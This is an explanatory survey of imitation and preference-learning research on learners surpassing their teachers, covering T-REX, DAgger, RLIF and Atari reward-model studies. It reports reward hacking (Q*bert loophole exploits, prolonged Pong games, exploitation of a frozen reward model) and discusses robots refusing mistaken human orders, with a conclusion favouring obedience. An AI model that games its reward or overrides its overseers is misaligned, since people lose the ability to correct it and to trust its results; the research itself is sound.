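A learner can beat its demonstrator even when the learned reward predicts the true reward poorly. Brown and colleagues checked how well learned rewards matched true scores on recordings far better than any demonstration. The two rose together in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They matched less closely in Pong, Q*bert and Hero, but two of these three are among the seven games in which the learner beat its demonstrator.

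In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won, so the learner was trained more to prolong games than to win them. It lost by an average of 2 points, compared with 6 for a demonstration. When the reward was learned from the workers' rankings, the learner lost by 13.

Q*bert has the most spectacular score in the table, but it is the weakest evidence that the learner understood the game. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colour, while being chased by enemies. The learner found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily over the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In later experiments with a related method, the learner exploited a known loophole in Q*bert that allows almost unlimited points. These learners score far higher than their demonstrators, but they would not satisfy a person who wanted the colours changed,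 and the high score could not have been predicted from the learned reward. Leaving out Pong and Q*bert, the learner beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games by following a reward that continued to track the true score.

### How far short must the demonstrator fall?

The T-REX experiments came without a theory of when the method should succeed. In the follow-up paper, Brown and colleagues proved a sufficient condition. It applies to any learner that optimises a reward built from a weighted sum of features, where the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrator if

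J(optimal) − J(demonstrations) > e_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ).

J is the total reward under the true reward function, so the left side is how far the average demonstration falls short of the best possible policy. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The term e is the learned reward's largest error in any single situation. The remaining term, e_Φ, is the largest difference, across all features, between the discounted totals of a feature that the learner and the best policy accumulate over time.

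The learner can fall short of the best policy by at most the right side of the formula. Differences in the features account for at most e_Φ of this shortfall, because the weights are limited. Errors in the learned reward add the most when that reward is too low by e in every situation the best policy reaches and too high by e in every situation the learner reaches. This adds 2e at each step before discounting, and the discount factors sum to 1 / (1 − γ), so the errors add at most 2e / (1 − γ). If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than the right side of the formula, the learner must outperform the demonstrator.

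With γ = 0.9, e = 0.01 and e_Φ = 0.1, the right side is 0.1 + 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.3. If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by 1.0, the learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator by at least 0.7. If the shortfall is only 0.4, the guaranteed margin shrinks to 0.1. At a shortfall of 0.2 there is no guarantee, and the learner could do worse than the demonstrator by as much as 0.1. The learner therefore needs a more accurate reward function to be sure of beating a better demonstrator.

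A learner that fails the condition may still outperform the demonstrator, since errors rarely combine in the worst possible way. The condition is also hard to check in advance, because nobody can calculate e without knowing the true reward in every situation, including those that no demonstration reached. A learner that surpasses its demonstrator is likely to enter those situations. And because the theorem compares the learner with the average demonstration, a learner can satisfy it without beating the demonstrator's best attempt.

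### Making a ranking out of noise

The same paper introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which requires no human rankings. It first clones the demonstrator's policy, then makes the clone play worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. For Atari games, the researchers used five levels of noise, from 2% random actions to 100%, and recorded 20 games at each. They ranked every recording with less noise above every recording with more, and ran T-REX on the ranked recordings.

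This works if the clone is better than random play and adding noise reliably makes it worse. If the clone has many actions to choose from and picks the best one 60% of the time, then making a share n of its actions random means it gets about 1 − 0.6 × (1 − n) of them wrong. That is 40% without noise, 70% when half its actions are random and nearly 100% when all of them are. The demonstrator was probably aiming for the features that are common in the cleaner recordings and rare in the noisy ones.

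The D-REX learner was tested on two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and it outperformed the best demonstration in all of them except Pong. It scored 95 against the best demonstration's 59 in Breakout and 248 against 134 in Enduro, but −9.5 against 14 in Pong. Excluding Q*bert because of its loophole, it scored 39% more than the best demonstration on average across the other six Atari games.

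Some of this improvement may have little to do with the demonstrator's aims. The researchers also trained a learner that didn't use the demonstrations and whose only reward was one point for every moment it stayed alive. It beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. It failed completely in Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, and D-REX outscored it in every game except Pong. The researchers also had to give D-REX recordings of a player doing nothing, ranked last, because otherwise the learner sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards.

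Noise cannot separate a demonstrator's goals from his habits. If he always pauses needlessly before a jump, the clone will pause too, and random actions will interrupt the pauses as well as the useful moves. Pausing will then be more common in the higher-ranked recordings, so the learned reward may favour it. A person who ranks real demonstrations can correct such a habit if some demonstrations lack it and the person notices that they are better.

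### Later methods

Researchers still use T-REX as a baseline. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tested a new method against T-REX but not D-REX, on the grounds that D-REX differs from T-REX only in where its rankings come from. Other recent work has looked for different kinds of extra information.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied demonstrators who know what they are doing but have poor controls. A joystick may move a robot arm in only a few directions at a time, so the operator has to keep switching modes and the demonstration is slow and jerky. The researchers assumed that the operator reaches the right goal and does as well as the joystick allows. They therefore ignored the operator's movements, used the demonstrations only to estimate how close each situation is to the goal, and rewarded the learner for getting closer.

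Shortcuts are hard to evaluate because they pass through situations that no demonstration covers. Suppose the learner leaves the demonstrated path 80 steps from the goal and takes a 10-step shortcut that rejoins it 20 steps from the goal. The method treats both ends as familiar and fills in the values between them, so each step of the shortcut counts as about six steps of progress. An earlier method assigned values near zero to unfamiliar situations, which discouraged the learner from exploring them.

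On a real robot arm, a pick-and-place task took 12 seconds with this method and 100 seconds with imitation. As with the memory-card robot, the method was compared with a clone of the operator, not with the operator. The robot plausibly beat the operator too, because the joystick forced the operator to move one axis at a time. The method would not help if the operator had misunderstood the task, since it treats the place where each demonstration ends as the goal.

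Another approach, used in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), combines imitation with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. The paper acknowledges that the learner's gains over the expert come partly from tasks in which seeking novelty happens to earn a high score. In such tasks, as with the reward for staying alive in Atari games, a learner can surpass the demonstrator without inferring the goal more accurately.

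*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring reward functions from imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, someone must set an upper limit on how far that person's performance falls short of the best possible. The method rules out any reward function under which a demonstrator would exceed their limit, and keeps the rest. Unlike a ranking, this approach can learn from demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks.

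Kim and colleagues proved that the surviving reward functions can come close to those that make the best policy optimal, even if none of the demonstrators is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrations rule out enough of the alternatives. They also constructed cases in which rankings of the T-REX and D-REX kind leave a fixed error in the learned reward, while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. These cases don't show that ranking usually fails. The method's guarantee depends on the stated limits being correct. If someone says that a demonstrator falls short by at most 5% and the real figure is 20%, the method will discard the true reward function.

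## What happens when the corrector is less skilled than the learner?

A learner can outperform the person who corrects it if it does more than copy that person's movements. It can learn from when the person stepped in, or treat the movements as suggestions and check them against a measure of success. A learner that only copies poor corrections ends up about as skilled as the person who gave them, and sometimes less.

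Robotics researchers first turned to corrections to solve a different problem, which affects learners even when the teacher is excellent.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth up to one point, and a robot trained to copy a perfect teacher picks the wrong movement 1% of the time. If each error lost only that step's point, the robot would lose about 1 point in total. But one error can lead to more, and in the worst case the robot earns nothing from its first error onward. Its chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in this worst case it loses about 37 of the 100 points on average.

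This is known as *compounding error*. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard bound on it. The clone's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most on the order of ε · H², where ε is the error rate and H is the number of steps. Here that is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is every point available, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the clone will earn any reward.

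### Asking about the situations the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works like this:

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of those situations.
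4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

The data now covers the learner's own mistakes and shows how the teacher would recover from them. The bound shrinks to the order of μ · ε · H, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and μ is the most points the robot can lose from one wrong movement if the teacher takes over afterwards. If μ is 1 point, the bound is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the robot can drop the peg out of reach, one mistake might lose 50 points, and the bound rises to 50. DAgger therefore helps most when the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes.

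People find DAgger awkward to use on a moving robot because they have to say what they would do without controlling the robot or seeing the effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) addressed this with *HG-DAgger* ("human-gated" DAgger), in which a person watches the robot, takes over when it goes wrong and hands back control when it is safe. The learner then trains on the person's actions during the takeover.

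When the teacher takes over matters even if the learner only copies. Liu and colleagues analysed a teacher who ignores any movement that lowers the score by less than a threshold p and takes over for the rest. If takeovers make up a share d of the steps, the learner falls short of the teacher by at most about p · H + d · ε · H². In the example, p = 0.005 and d = 0.01 give a bound of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points. If the teacher controlled every step, the bound would return to 100 because the data would no longer include any of the learner's own mistakes.

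These bounds all measure the learner's distance from the teacher. If a perfect policy earns 100 points and the teacher earns 20, a learner within 1 point of the teacher is guaranteed only 19. The learner might do better by luck, or because copying averages out some of the teacher's scattered mistakes, but DAgger trains it to match the teacher, so asking the teacher more questions brings its score closer to 20.

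### When someone can measure the outcome

A learner can aim higher than its teacher if it can observe how well each attempt turned out. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, developed a method called LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) for language-processing tasks such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The learner makes a series of decisions, and the training program can count the errors in the finished analysis. The teacher is another program, which may be a poor one. For each decision in a training sentence, LOLS does the following:

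1. It runs the learner's policy up to that decision.
2. It tries every available option.
3. It completes the analysis from each option, choosing at random whether the teacher or the learner makes the remaining decisions.
4. It counts the errors in each completed analysis and trains the policy to prefer the options that led to fewer errors.

The learner uses the teacher only to help estimate how good each option is, rather than copying its decisions. A poor teacher can make these estimates wrong. Suppose a chess move leads to a position that a strong player would win but the teacher always loses. The move looks bad if the teacher finishes every game. But if the learner finishes half of them, the move will start to look good once the learner can win from there.

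Chang and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds however bad the teacher is. Write J for a policy's expected error, β for the probability that the teacher finishes, and G for the total improvement available from changing the learner's decisions one at a time. Then

β · (J(learner) − J(teacher)) + (1 − β) · G ≤ training error.

G is never negative. If the training error is small and the learner is no better than the teacher, G must be small, so changing any single decision would barely help. If G is large, the first term must be negative, so the learner already makes fewer errors than the teacher. The training-error term does not always shrink to zero, even with unlimited data.

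The researchers tested LOLS on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The table shows the percentage of words that the learner attached to the correct parent word in the sentence's structure.

| Teacher | Teacher always finishes | Either may finish (LOLS) | Learner always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best possible decisions | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Makes arbitrary decisions | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

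With LOLS, replacing the best possible teacher with an arbitrary one lowered the score by only about one percentage point. Most of the useful information evidently came from the error counts, which the program could compute because it had the correct analysis of every training sentence. A learner that ignored the teacher altogether still scored about 87%.

Chang and colleagues also proved that learning from a poor starting point can be extremely slow. They constructed problems with T yes-or-no decisions in which any method that changes one decision at a time needs on the order of 2ᵀ updates before no single change helps. That is about a million updates for 20 decisions and about 10³⁰ for 100. This is a worst case, and the learners in the experiments needed only five passes over the data. A learner may also overtake a poor teacher well before it runs out of single changes that help.

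LOLS is hard to use on robots because it has to return to the same decision repeatedly to try each option, which is easy with a sentence but hard with a jammed peg. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement*, avoid this with a simpler method called LOKI. The learner imitates the teacher for a randomly chosen number of rounds, then switches to ordinary reinforcement learning on the measured costs. They proved that this works about as well as starting reinforcement learning from the teacher's own policy. Without the switch, they argue, even imitation methods that use costs generally do no better than making the best choice now and assuming the teacher will make all the later ones.

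### Treating a takeover as a penalty

LOLS and LOKI need someone to measure outcomes, which is hard for tasks such as unfolding cloth. The *RLIF* method needs neither measured outcomes nor skilled corrections, because its only reward is the penalty of −1 just before each takeover. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, an attempt with three takeovers scores −3 and one with none scores 0.

The person may take over, steer for a few steps and hand back control several times in one attempt. The learner stores all the experience, including the person's movements, and trains on it with reinforcement learning, which can trace a penalty back to earlier movements that made a takeover likely. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but one that learns to avoid takeovers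 can learn not to get so close.

The person's movements can therefore be poor. But the person must be more likely to step in when the learner is doing badly, since the reward depends only on whether the person steps in.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, with scores scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. They also simulated the teacher, which judged movements using a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from making a given movement in a given situation. The teacher took over with a probability of about 95% when its own movement had a clearly higher estimated value than the learner's, and about 5% otherwise.

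| Score of the teacher's own movements | RLIF, takeovers timed by judgement | RLIF, takeovers timed at random | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 20 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |

With the worst teacher, the RLIF learner scored 103 and the two copying methods scored 12. When takeovers were timed by judgement, RLIF scored about 100 with every teacher. When they came at random, it scored 107, 76 and 19 with the three teachers, close to the teachers' own scores of 110, 70 and 20. The worst teacher's movements lacked the skill that RLIF showed, so the learner must have gained it from the timing of the takeovers.

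However, the learner did not reach 103 from takeovers alone. Its training data started with ten recordings from an expert dataset, and a policy cloned from those recordings scored 44. HG-DAgger started with the same recordings, but copying the worst teacher lowered its score to 12.

The comparison also favours RLIF because its simulated teacher used a value function to time the takeovers. For the HG-DAgger scores in the table, the teacher took over when the learner's movement differed enough from its own. RLIF's teacher was therefore a much better judge of when to take over, and the table does not show how much of RLIF's advantage came from the learning method. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also mattered, since a different one, IQL, scored only 47 with the worst teacher even when the takeovers were well timed.

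### Results with a worse judge

The value function behind the main results was very good, since it came from training at a level of about 110. The learner that scored 103 had therefore surpassed the teacher's movements but not the standard the teacher used to judge it. Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with value functions trained on data from weaker policies.

| Score of the teacher's own movements | Judge trained at about 110 | Judge trained at about 60 | Judge trained at about 10 |
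|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 86 | 79 |
| About 20 | 103 | 67 | 34 |

With the teacher whose movements were worst, the learner's score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34 as the teacher's judgement got worse. The score of 34 was still above the level of both the teacher's movements and its judgement, but it was below the 44 from cloning the starting recordings, so the feedback had become harmful. Skilled movements partly made up for poor judgement, giving a score of 79, although this varied widely between training runs.

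This is probably the most important result on whether a learner can surpass its teacher. A learner trained this way needs a teacher who can tell when the learner is doing the task badly, even if the teacher can't do it well. The teacher in the simulation could also judge in a way that few people can, because its value function scored every movement at every moment.

Luo and colleagues also proved a bound that separates the two abilities. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V(movements) the value of the policy the teacher uses to act, and V(judgement) the value of the policy the teacher uses as a standard. Then

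V* − V(learner) ≤ min[V* − V(judgement), V* − V(movements)] + δ · ε / (1 − γ).

Here δ is how much worse a movement has to be before the teacher objects, ε measures how often the learner departs from the teacher's two policies, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the teacher's standard 95 and the teacher's movements 20. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2, so the learner falls short of the best policy by at most 5 + 2 = 7. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses only the teacher's movements, so it allows a shortfall of up to 80 + 2 = 82.

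The theorem does not fully explain the walking robot result, though. It assumes that the teacher's own movements would never trigger a takeover, which limits how far those movements can fall below the standard. The simulated teacher also compared the learner's movements with its own rather than the best available, so a learner could have avoided most takeovers just by moving as badly as the teacher. The expert recordings in the starting data may have helped the learner find better movements.

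The method also worked with a human operator on a real robot. For each task, the arm started with five mediocre recordings. It learned to insert the peg in six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes, and then succeeded in all 20 trials. It learned to unfold the cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials. These success rates show that a person's takeovers can train a working policy. They do not show that the robot surpassed the operator, because they do not measure how well the operator could do the tasks.

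### How real people step in

*Q-OIL* compared simulated teachers with real ones. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers trained their own value functions for the tasks to analyse the participants' takeovers.

The quality of the robot's latest movement was a poor predictor of when people took over, because it was nearly the same just before a takeover as at other times. People tended to take over after the robot had made no progress for a while, so the mistake responsible could have come many steps earlier. *RLIF* penalizes the step just before the takeover, so the learner may need a lot of experience to work out which earlier movement caused the problem.

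People's corrections were also worse than their demonstrations. After a typical corrective movement, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best movement, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. In about 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person stepped in. Depending on the person, only 52% to 70% of corrective movements were better than the one the robot would have made.

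Four people then helped train learners on two simulated tasks, using six methods. RLIF failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. The peg experiment may not have allowed many more steps, since 20 minutes at ten commands a second is at most 12,000. One possible reason for the different results is that a peg attempt lasted at most five seconds, which left little time between a mistake and the takeover it caused, while an attempt at the longer simulated task took about 400 steps.

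In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the harm of late takeovers. They trained a simulated humanoid robot with HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, varying only how late the teacher stepped in. The learner scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. A teacher who steps in late shows the learner how to recover from a mistake, but not what it should have done earlier to prevent it.

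One solution is to learn a cost function from the teacher's takeovers. The cost function is trained to rate a stretch of driving that led to a takeover as worse than one that did not, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that turns comparisons into rewards. The teacher also rates roughly how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 (a minor slip) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The learner copies the teacher's movements and also tries to keep the learned cost low.

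In a simulated highway task with human teachers, 85% of the HG-DAgger learner's drives ended early, usually in a crash or off the road. The new method reduced this to 50%. When the researchers added unsupervised drives and automatically labelled any that ended early as failures, the share fell to 34%. The first improvement came from information about the takeovers, and the second from a failure signal that needed no teacher. The gains were much smaller at a simulated intersection, where 40% of drives ended early instead of 45%, and the share that reached their destination did not increase.

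Zhu and colleagues assume the teacher's own movements are optimal, so their method helps when a skilled teacher reacts late but would copy an unskilled teacher's mistakes.

### What corrections add to a success signal

Recent robot systems usually combine corrections with a direct measure of success, which makes it harder to say what the corrections contribute. For example, HIL-SERL, a 2024 system that learned to install memory cards, got its reward from a classifier trained to recognise success and added the operator's corrections to the experience it learned from. The corrections helped it reach its first successes, but the classifier determined what it eventually learned to do, because a correction that led nowhere earned no reward and the learner could abandon it.

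A success signal gives the learner a target that does not depend on the operator's skill, but it does not guarantee fast learning. In the test with four people, HIL-SERL had such a signal and still failed to learn within the same limits as RLIF.

*Q-OIL* also uses a success signal, but gives corrections more influence. It adds a small bonus to each movement that a person makes during a takeover, so that the learner explores similar movements early on. The learner might then get stuck on purpose to trigger a takeover and earn the bonus. To prevent this, the system keeps one value function that counts only success, and a second that adds the bonus for the current movement but uses the first to value everything that happens later. The bonus therefore never raises the value of the steps leading up to a takeover. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus matters less and learning depends mainly on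 the success signal.

The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot, starting with a large pretrained model. After training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for a similar method without the bonus. On a task of pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the figures were 70% and 30%. Both methods used corrections and a success signal, so the difference suggests that how a system uses corrections can matter a great deal. The evidence is limited, however, because each method was tested on only ten pouring attempts.

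The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a similar approach on a larger scale with π∗0.6, a model it described in November 2025. The model learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by human operators. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a value function trained on those labels estimates which movements brought the robot closer to finishing. The policy then learns to produce the movements that did better than expected. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

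Those comparisons are with other versions of the model, so they don't show that the robot outperformed its operators. They also don't isolate the effect of corrections, which the system always treated as good movements. That assumption is reasonable for expert operators, but participants in the *Q-OIL* study often made movements no better than the robot's.

### When should a robot ignore a correction?

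In all of these systems, the person can take control at any time. But a learner that knows more than its teacher might do better by refusing. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this possibility in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, using a model in which a person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers what the person wants from the orders so far, then decides whether to carry out the latest one.

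A robot should always obey a person who always orders the best action. But if the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences can do better than one that follows every order, because it can recognise mistaken orders instead of carrying them out.

Suppose a person tells a robot arm whether to insert each part quickly or slowly. The 30% of parts that are fragile should be inserted slowly and the rest quickly, and the person gives the right order 90% of the time. A robot that always obeys will be right 90% of the time. A robot that can tell which parts are fragile can learn from many orders that the person wants those parts inserted slowly. It will then be right nearly every time, even when the person gives the wrong order.

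Now suppose the robot's model of the task leaves out fragility. The person orders it to go fast 66% of the time and slowly 34% of the time, for no reason it can detect. It may conclude that the person always wants speed and that the slow orders are mistakes. If it ignores them, it will be right only 70% of the time, which is worse than obeying. It will also break every fragile part, including the ones the person correctly told it to insert slowly.

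Milli and colleagues found that a robot performs worse when its model omits something the person cares about, because the robot then mistakes sensible orders for errors. Including irrelevant features is less harmful, because the robot can find more ways to make sense of an order and so obeys more often. They also considered robots that misjudge how reliable the person is, and concluded that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

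## Do ratings let an agent go further than demonstrations?

Ratings can teach a learner to do things its teachers cannot, as long as someone can tell which of two attempts is better. Researchers can test this in games and simulated control tasks, where they hide the true score during training and check the learner against it afterwards. In these tests, learners trained on ratings beat a human demonstrator in a few games and fell far short in others. When raters wanted something different from the score, the learners followed the raters' preferences.

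### A backflip that nobody demonstrated

The modern version of this approach began with a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues. In its best-known example, the researchers compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and Hopper, a simulated robot made of a single jointed leg, learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. They used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a learner in the driving game Enduro to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them.

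Nobody had to demonstrate a backflip to the robot, which would have been hard with a body like Hopper's. According to the 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, people also find it hard to judge individual movements of robots with non-human bodies, so comparing whole stretches of behaviour is more natural.

A backflip has no official score, so the researchers judged the result from video. They also tested the method on tasks that do have a score, which they hid from the learner while paid contractors compared clips. Each comparison took the contractors three to five seconds, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. In parallel runs, a program labelled the pairs instead, choosing whichever clip had scored higher.

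On the simulated robots, 700 of these computed labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as computed labels to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, for which human labels did clearly better, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk.

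The contractors supplied 5,500 labels for each of seven Atari games. In most games, the learner did about as well with these as with the same number of computed labels, or slightly worse. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro it did better with human labels. A beginner rarely overtakes a car by chance, so it learns little from the score at first, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

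The researchers ran each task only once with human labels, so small differences mean little. They also did not compare the learners with human players. The results show that ratings can replace a score, but not that the learners surpassed a teacher.

### Ratings after demonstrations

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared learners with a demonstrator. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine rounds of each of nine games. The learner first imitated the recordings, then improved by optimising a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons of clips. For the scores below, a program labelled the comparisons and also ranked the demonstrator's clips above the learner's early ones. The last column shows the scores of a learner that had the demonstrations and the true score.

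| Game | Demonstrator's average | Learner with comparisons | Learner with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
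| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in two games, Pong and Enduro. In Breakout, the learner's average score also exceeded the demonstrator's best score of 79, but its results varied widely between runs, depending on whether it discovered how to tunnel behind the wall of bricks, which the demonstrator never did.

The demonstrator was weak in the games where the learner outperformed him. He lost at Pong by 8 points on average, and the researchers call his Enduro play relatively poor. The demonstrations that the T-REX learners had to beat were also weak.

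The comparisons were probably not the main obstacle in most of the other games. The learner trained with comparisons fell short of the demonstrator in six games, and in five of them the learner trained with the true score fell short too. In the sixth, Hero, the learner with the true score did much better than the demonstrator. The two learners' results are only roughly comparable, because the one with the true score received a reward for every step, while the other had feedback on less than 1% of its experience.

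Comparisons also require some good behaviour for the rater to prefer, and there is none if every clip shows aimless wandering. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, learners without demonstrations made no progress. Demonstrations gave the learner a starting point and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

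A comparison also shows which of two clips the rater thinks is better, but not by how much. A rater gives the same answer whether the rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. To learn that the second gap is larger, the reward model needs other comparisons with clips whose rewards fall in between.

### When raters and the score disagree

In another set of runs, contractors labelled the clips. Agents trained with their labels played better than agents trained with computed labels in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about equally well in the other games.

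The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added random mistakes at these rates to the computed labels, the effect was small in most games but serious in Montezuma's Revenge. Random error therefore explains part of the problem in that game, but probably little of it in Pong and Breakout.

In those two games, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the learner sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise deaths, and the learner became passive. Someone might reasonably want the character to survive, so this preference is a mistake only if the score is the goal. Either way, the learner picked up what the raters consistently preferred. Doubling the number of human labels improved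 play in Pong, so the raters' preference was not the only thing limiting that learner.

### Optimising a frozen reward model

Correct labels are not enough if people stop supplying them while the agent is learning. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new learner from scratch. In no game did the new learner do significantly better than the original, even though having a fully trained reward model from the start should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. During training in these three games, the reward predicted by the model rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

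The reward model had learned from clips of an earlier learner's play. The new learner found behaviour that those clips didn't cover and the model overvalued, and repeated it. When labelling continues during training, such behaviour soon appears in the clips, raters mark it down, and the reward model adjusts. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training too.

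Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong when they collected all the labels at the beginning. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Raters can easily spot an endless rally, but they may find it harder to notice when a language model over-optimises its reward model.

### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

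These experiments used different tasks and methods, so they do not show whether comparisons are better than other kinds of feedback. In a 2025 study, Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback in the same ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. Four were demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and scores from 1 to 10. The fifth was a *description*, which gives a value to a group of similar situations and movements, and the sixth compared two such groups.

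Programs supplied all the feedback, using the true reward or the behaviour of expert policies. For each kind of feedback, the researchers generated datasets of about 10,000 examples, fitted a reward model, froze it and trained a new learner on it.

Both kinds of description generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. In three environments, some learners matched the experts. For the swimming robot and Ant, learners did much worse than they did with the true reward.

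The success of descriptions may not carry over to human raters. Each simulated description contained the average true reward for a small group of situations, a number that a person would struggle to supply. Each comparison indicated only which of two stretches of up to 50 steps was better. The ranking of feedback types therefore depends partly on how much information the researchers put into each label.

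Adding random noise to the labels hurt learners trained on scores and comparisons more than those trained on descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes even improved learners trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. The researchers did not test what happens when all raters make the same mistake.

Combining types of feedback helped in some cases. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the average of all six reward models did as well as the best single one. On a two-legged walker, the average did no better than the typical single model. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, pairs of feedback types beat both of their components whenever they excluded corrections, the weakest type there, which suggests that one poor source of feedback can make a simple average worse.

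The learners mostly did not surpass the experts, whichever type of feedback they used. The researchers had expected this result from reward models fitted to a fixed collection of attempts, so it is only weak evidence that ratings cannot take an agent further than demonstrations.

### Why comparisons can rule out more

With unlimited feedback and no mistakes, comparisons leave fewer possible reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If Φ lists the feature totals of a trajectory and w the unknown weights, each piece of feedback supplies one or more conditions of the form

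w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0.

Demonstrations and corrections only rank trajectories that share a starting situation, and a demonstration does not rank the trajectories inferior to it against each other. A comparison can rank any two trajectories, including two poor ones or two with different starts. The full set of comparisons therefore includes every ranking that demonstrations and corrections provide, and others they cannot.

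Suppose a robot arm earns 1 point for fitting a peg and loses c points for every scratch on the finished part. The true value of c is 0.2, but the learner doesn't know it. Some parts arrive unscratched, and the arm can fit the peg without scratching the part, fit it but make two scratches, or leave it out. Other parts arrive with three scratches, and the arm can only fit the peg or leave it out.

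| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | Most informative new fact | Remaining values of c |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | On a clean part, fitting the peg without scratches is best | 0 or more |
| Corrections | On a clean part, fitting the peg with two scratches beats leaving it out | 0 to 0.5 |
| Comparisons | A fitted peg in a part with three scratches beats a clean part with no peg | 0 to 0.33 |

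The narrower range matters if the arm later meets a clean part and can fit the peg only by scratching the part three times. From the comparisons, the learner knows that fitting the peg is at least as good as leaving it out, which it could not know from demonstrations or corrections. But if every part in training had arrived clean, corrections would have left the same range as comparisons. The proof assumes there is at least one informative pair that the other feedback does not already settle.

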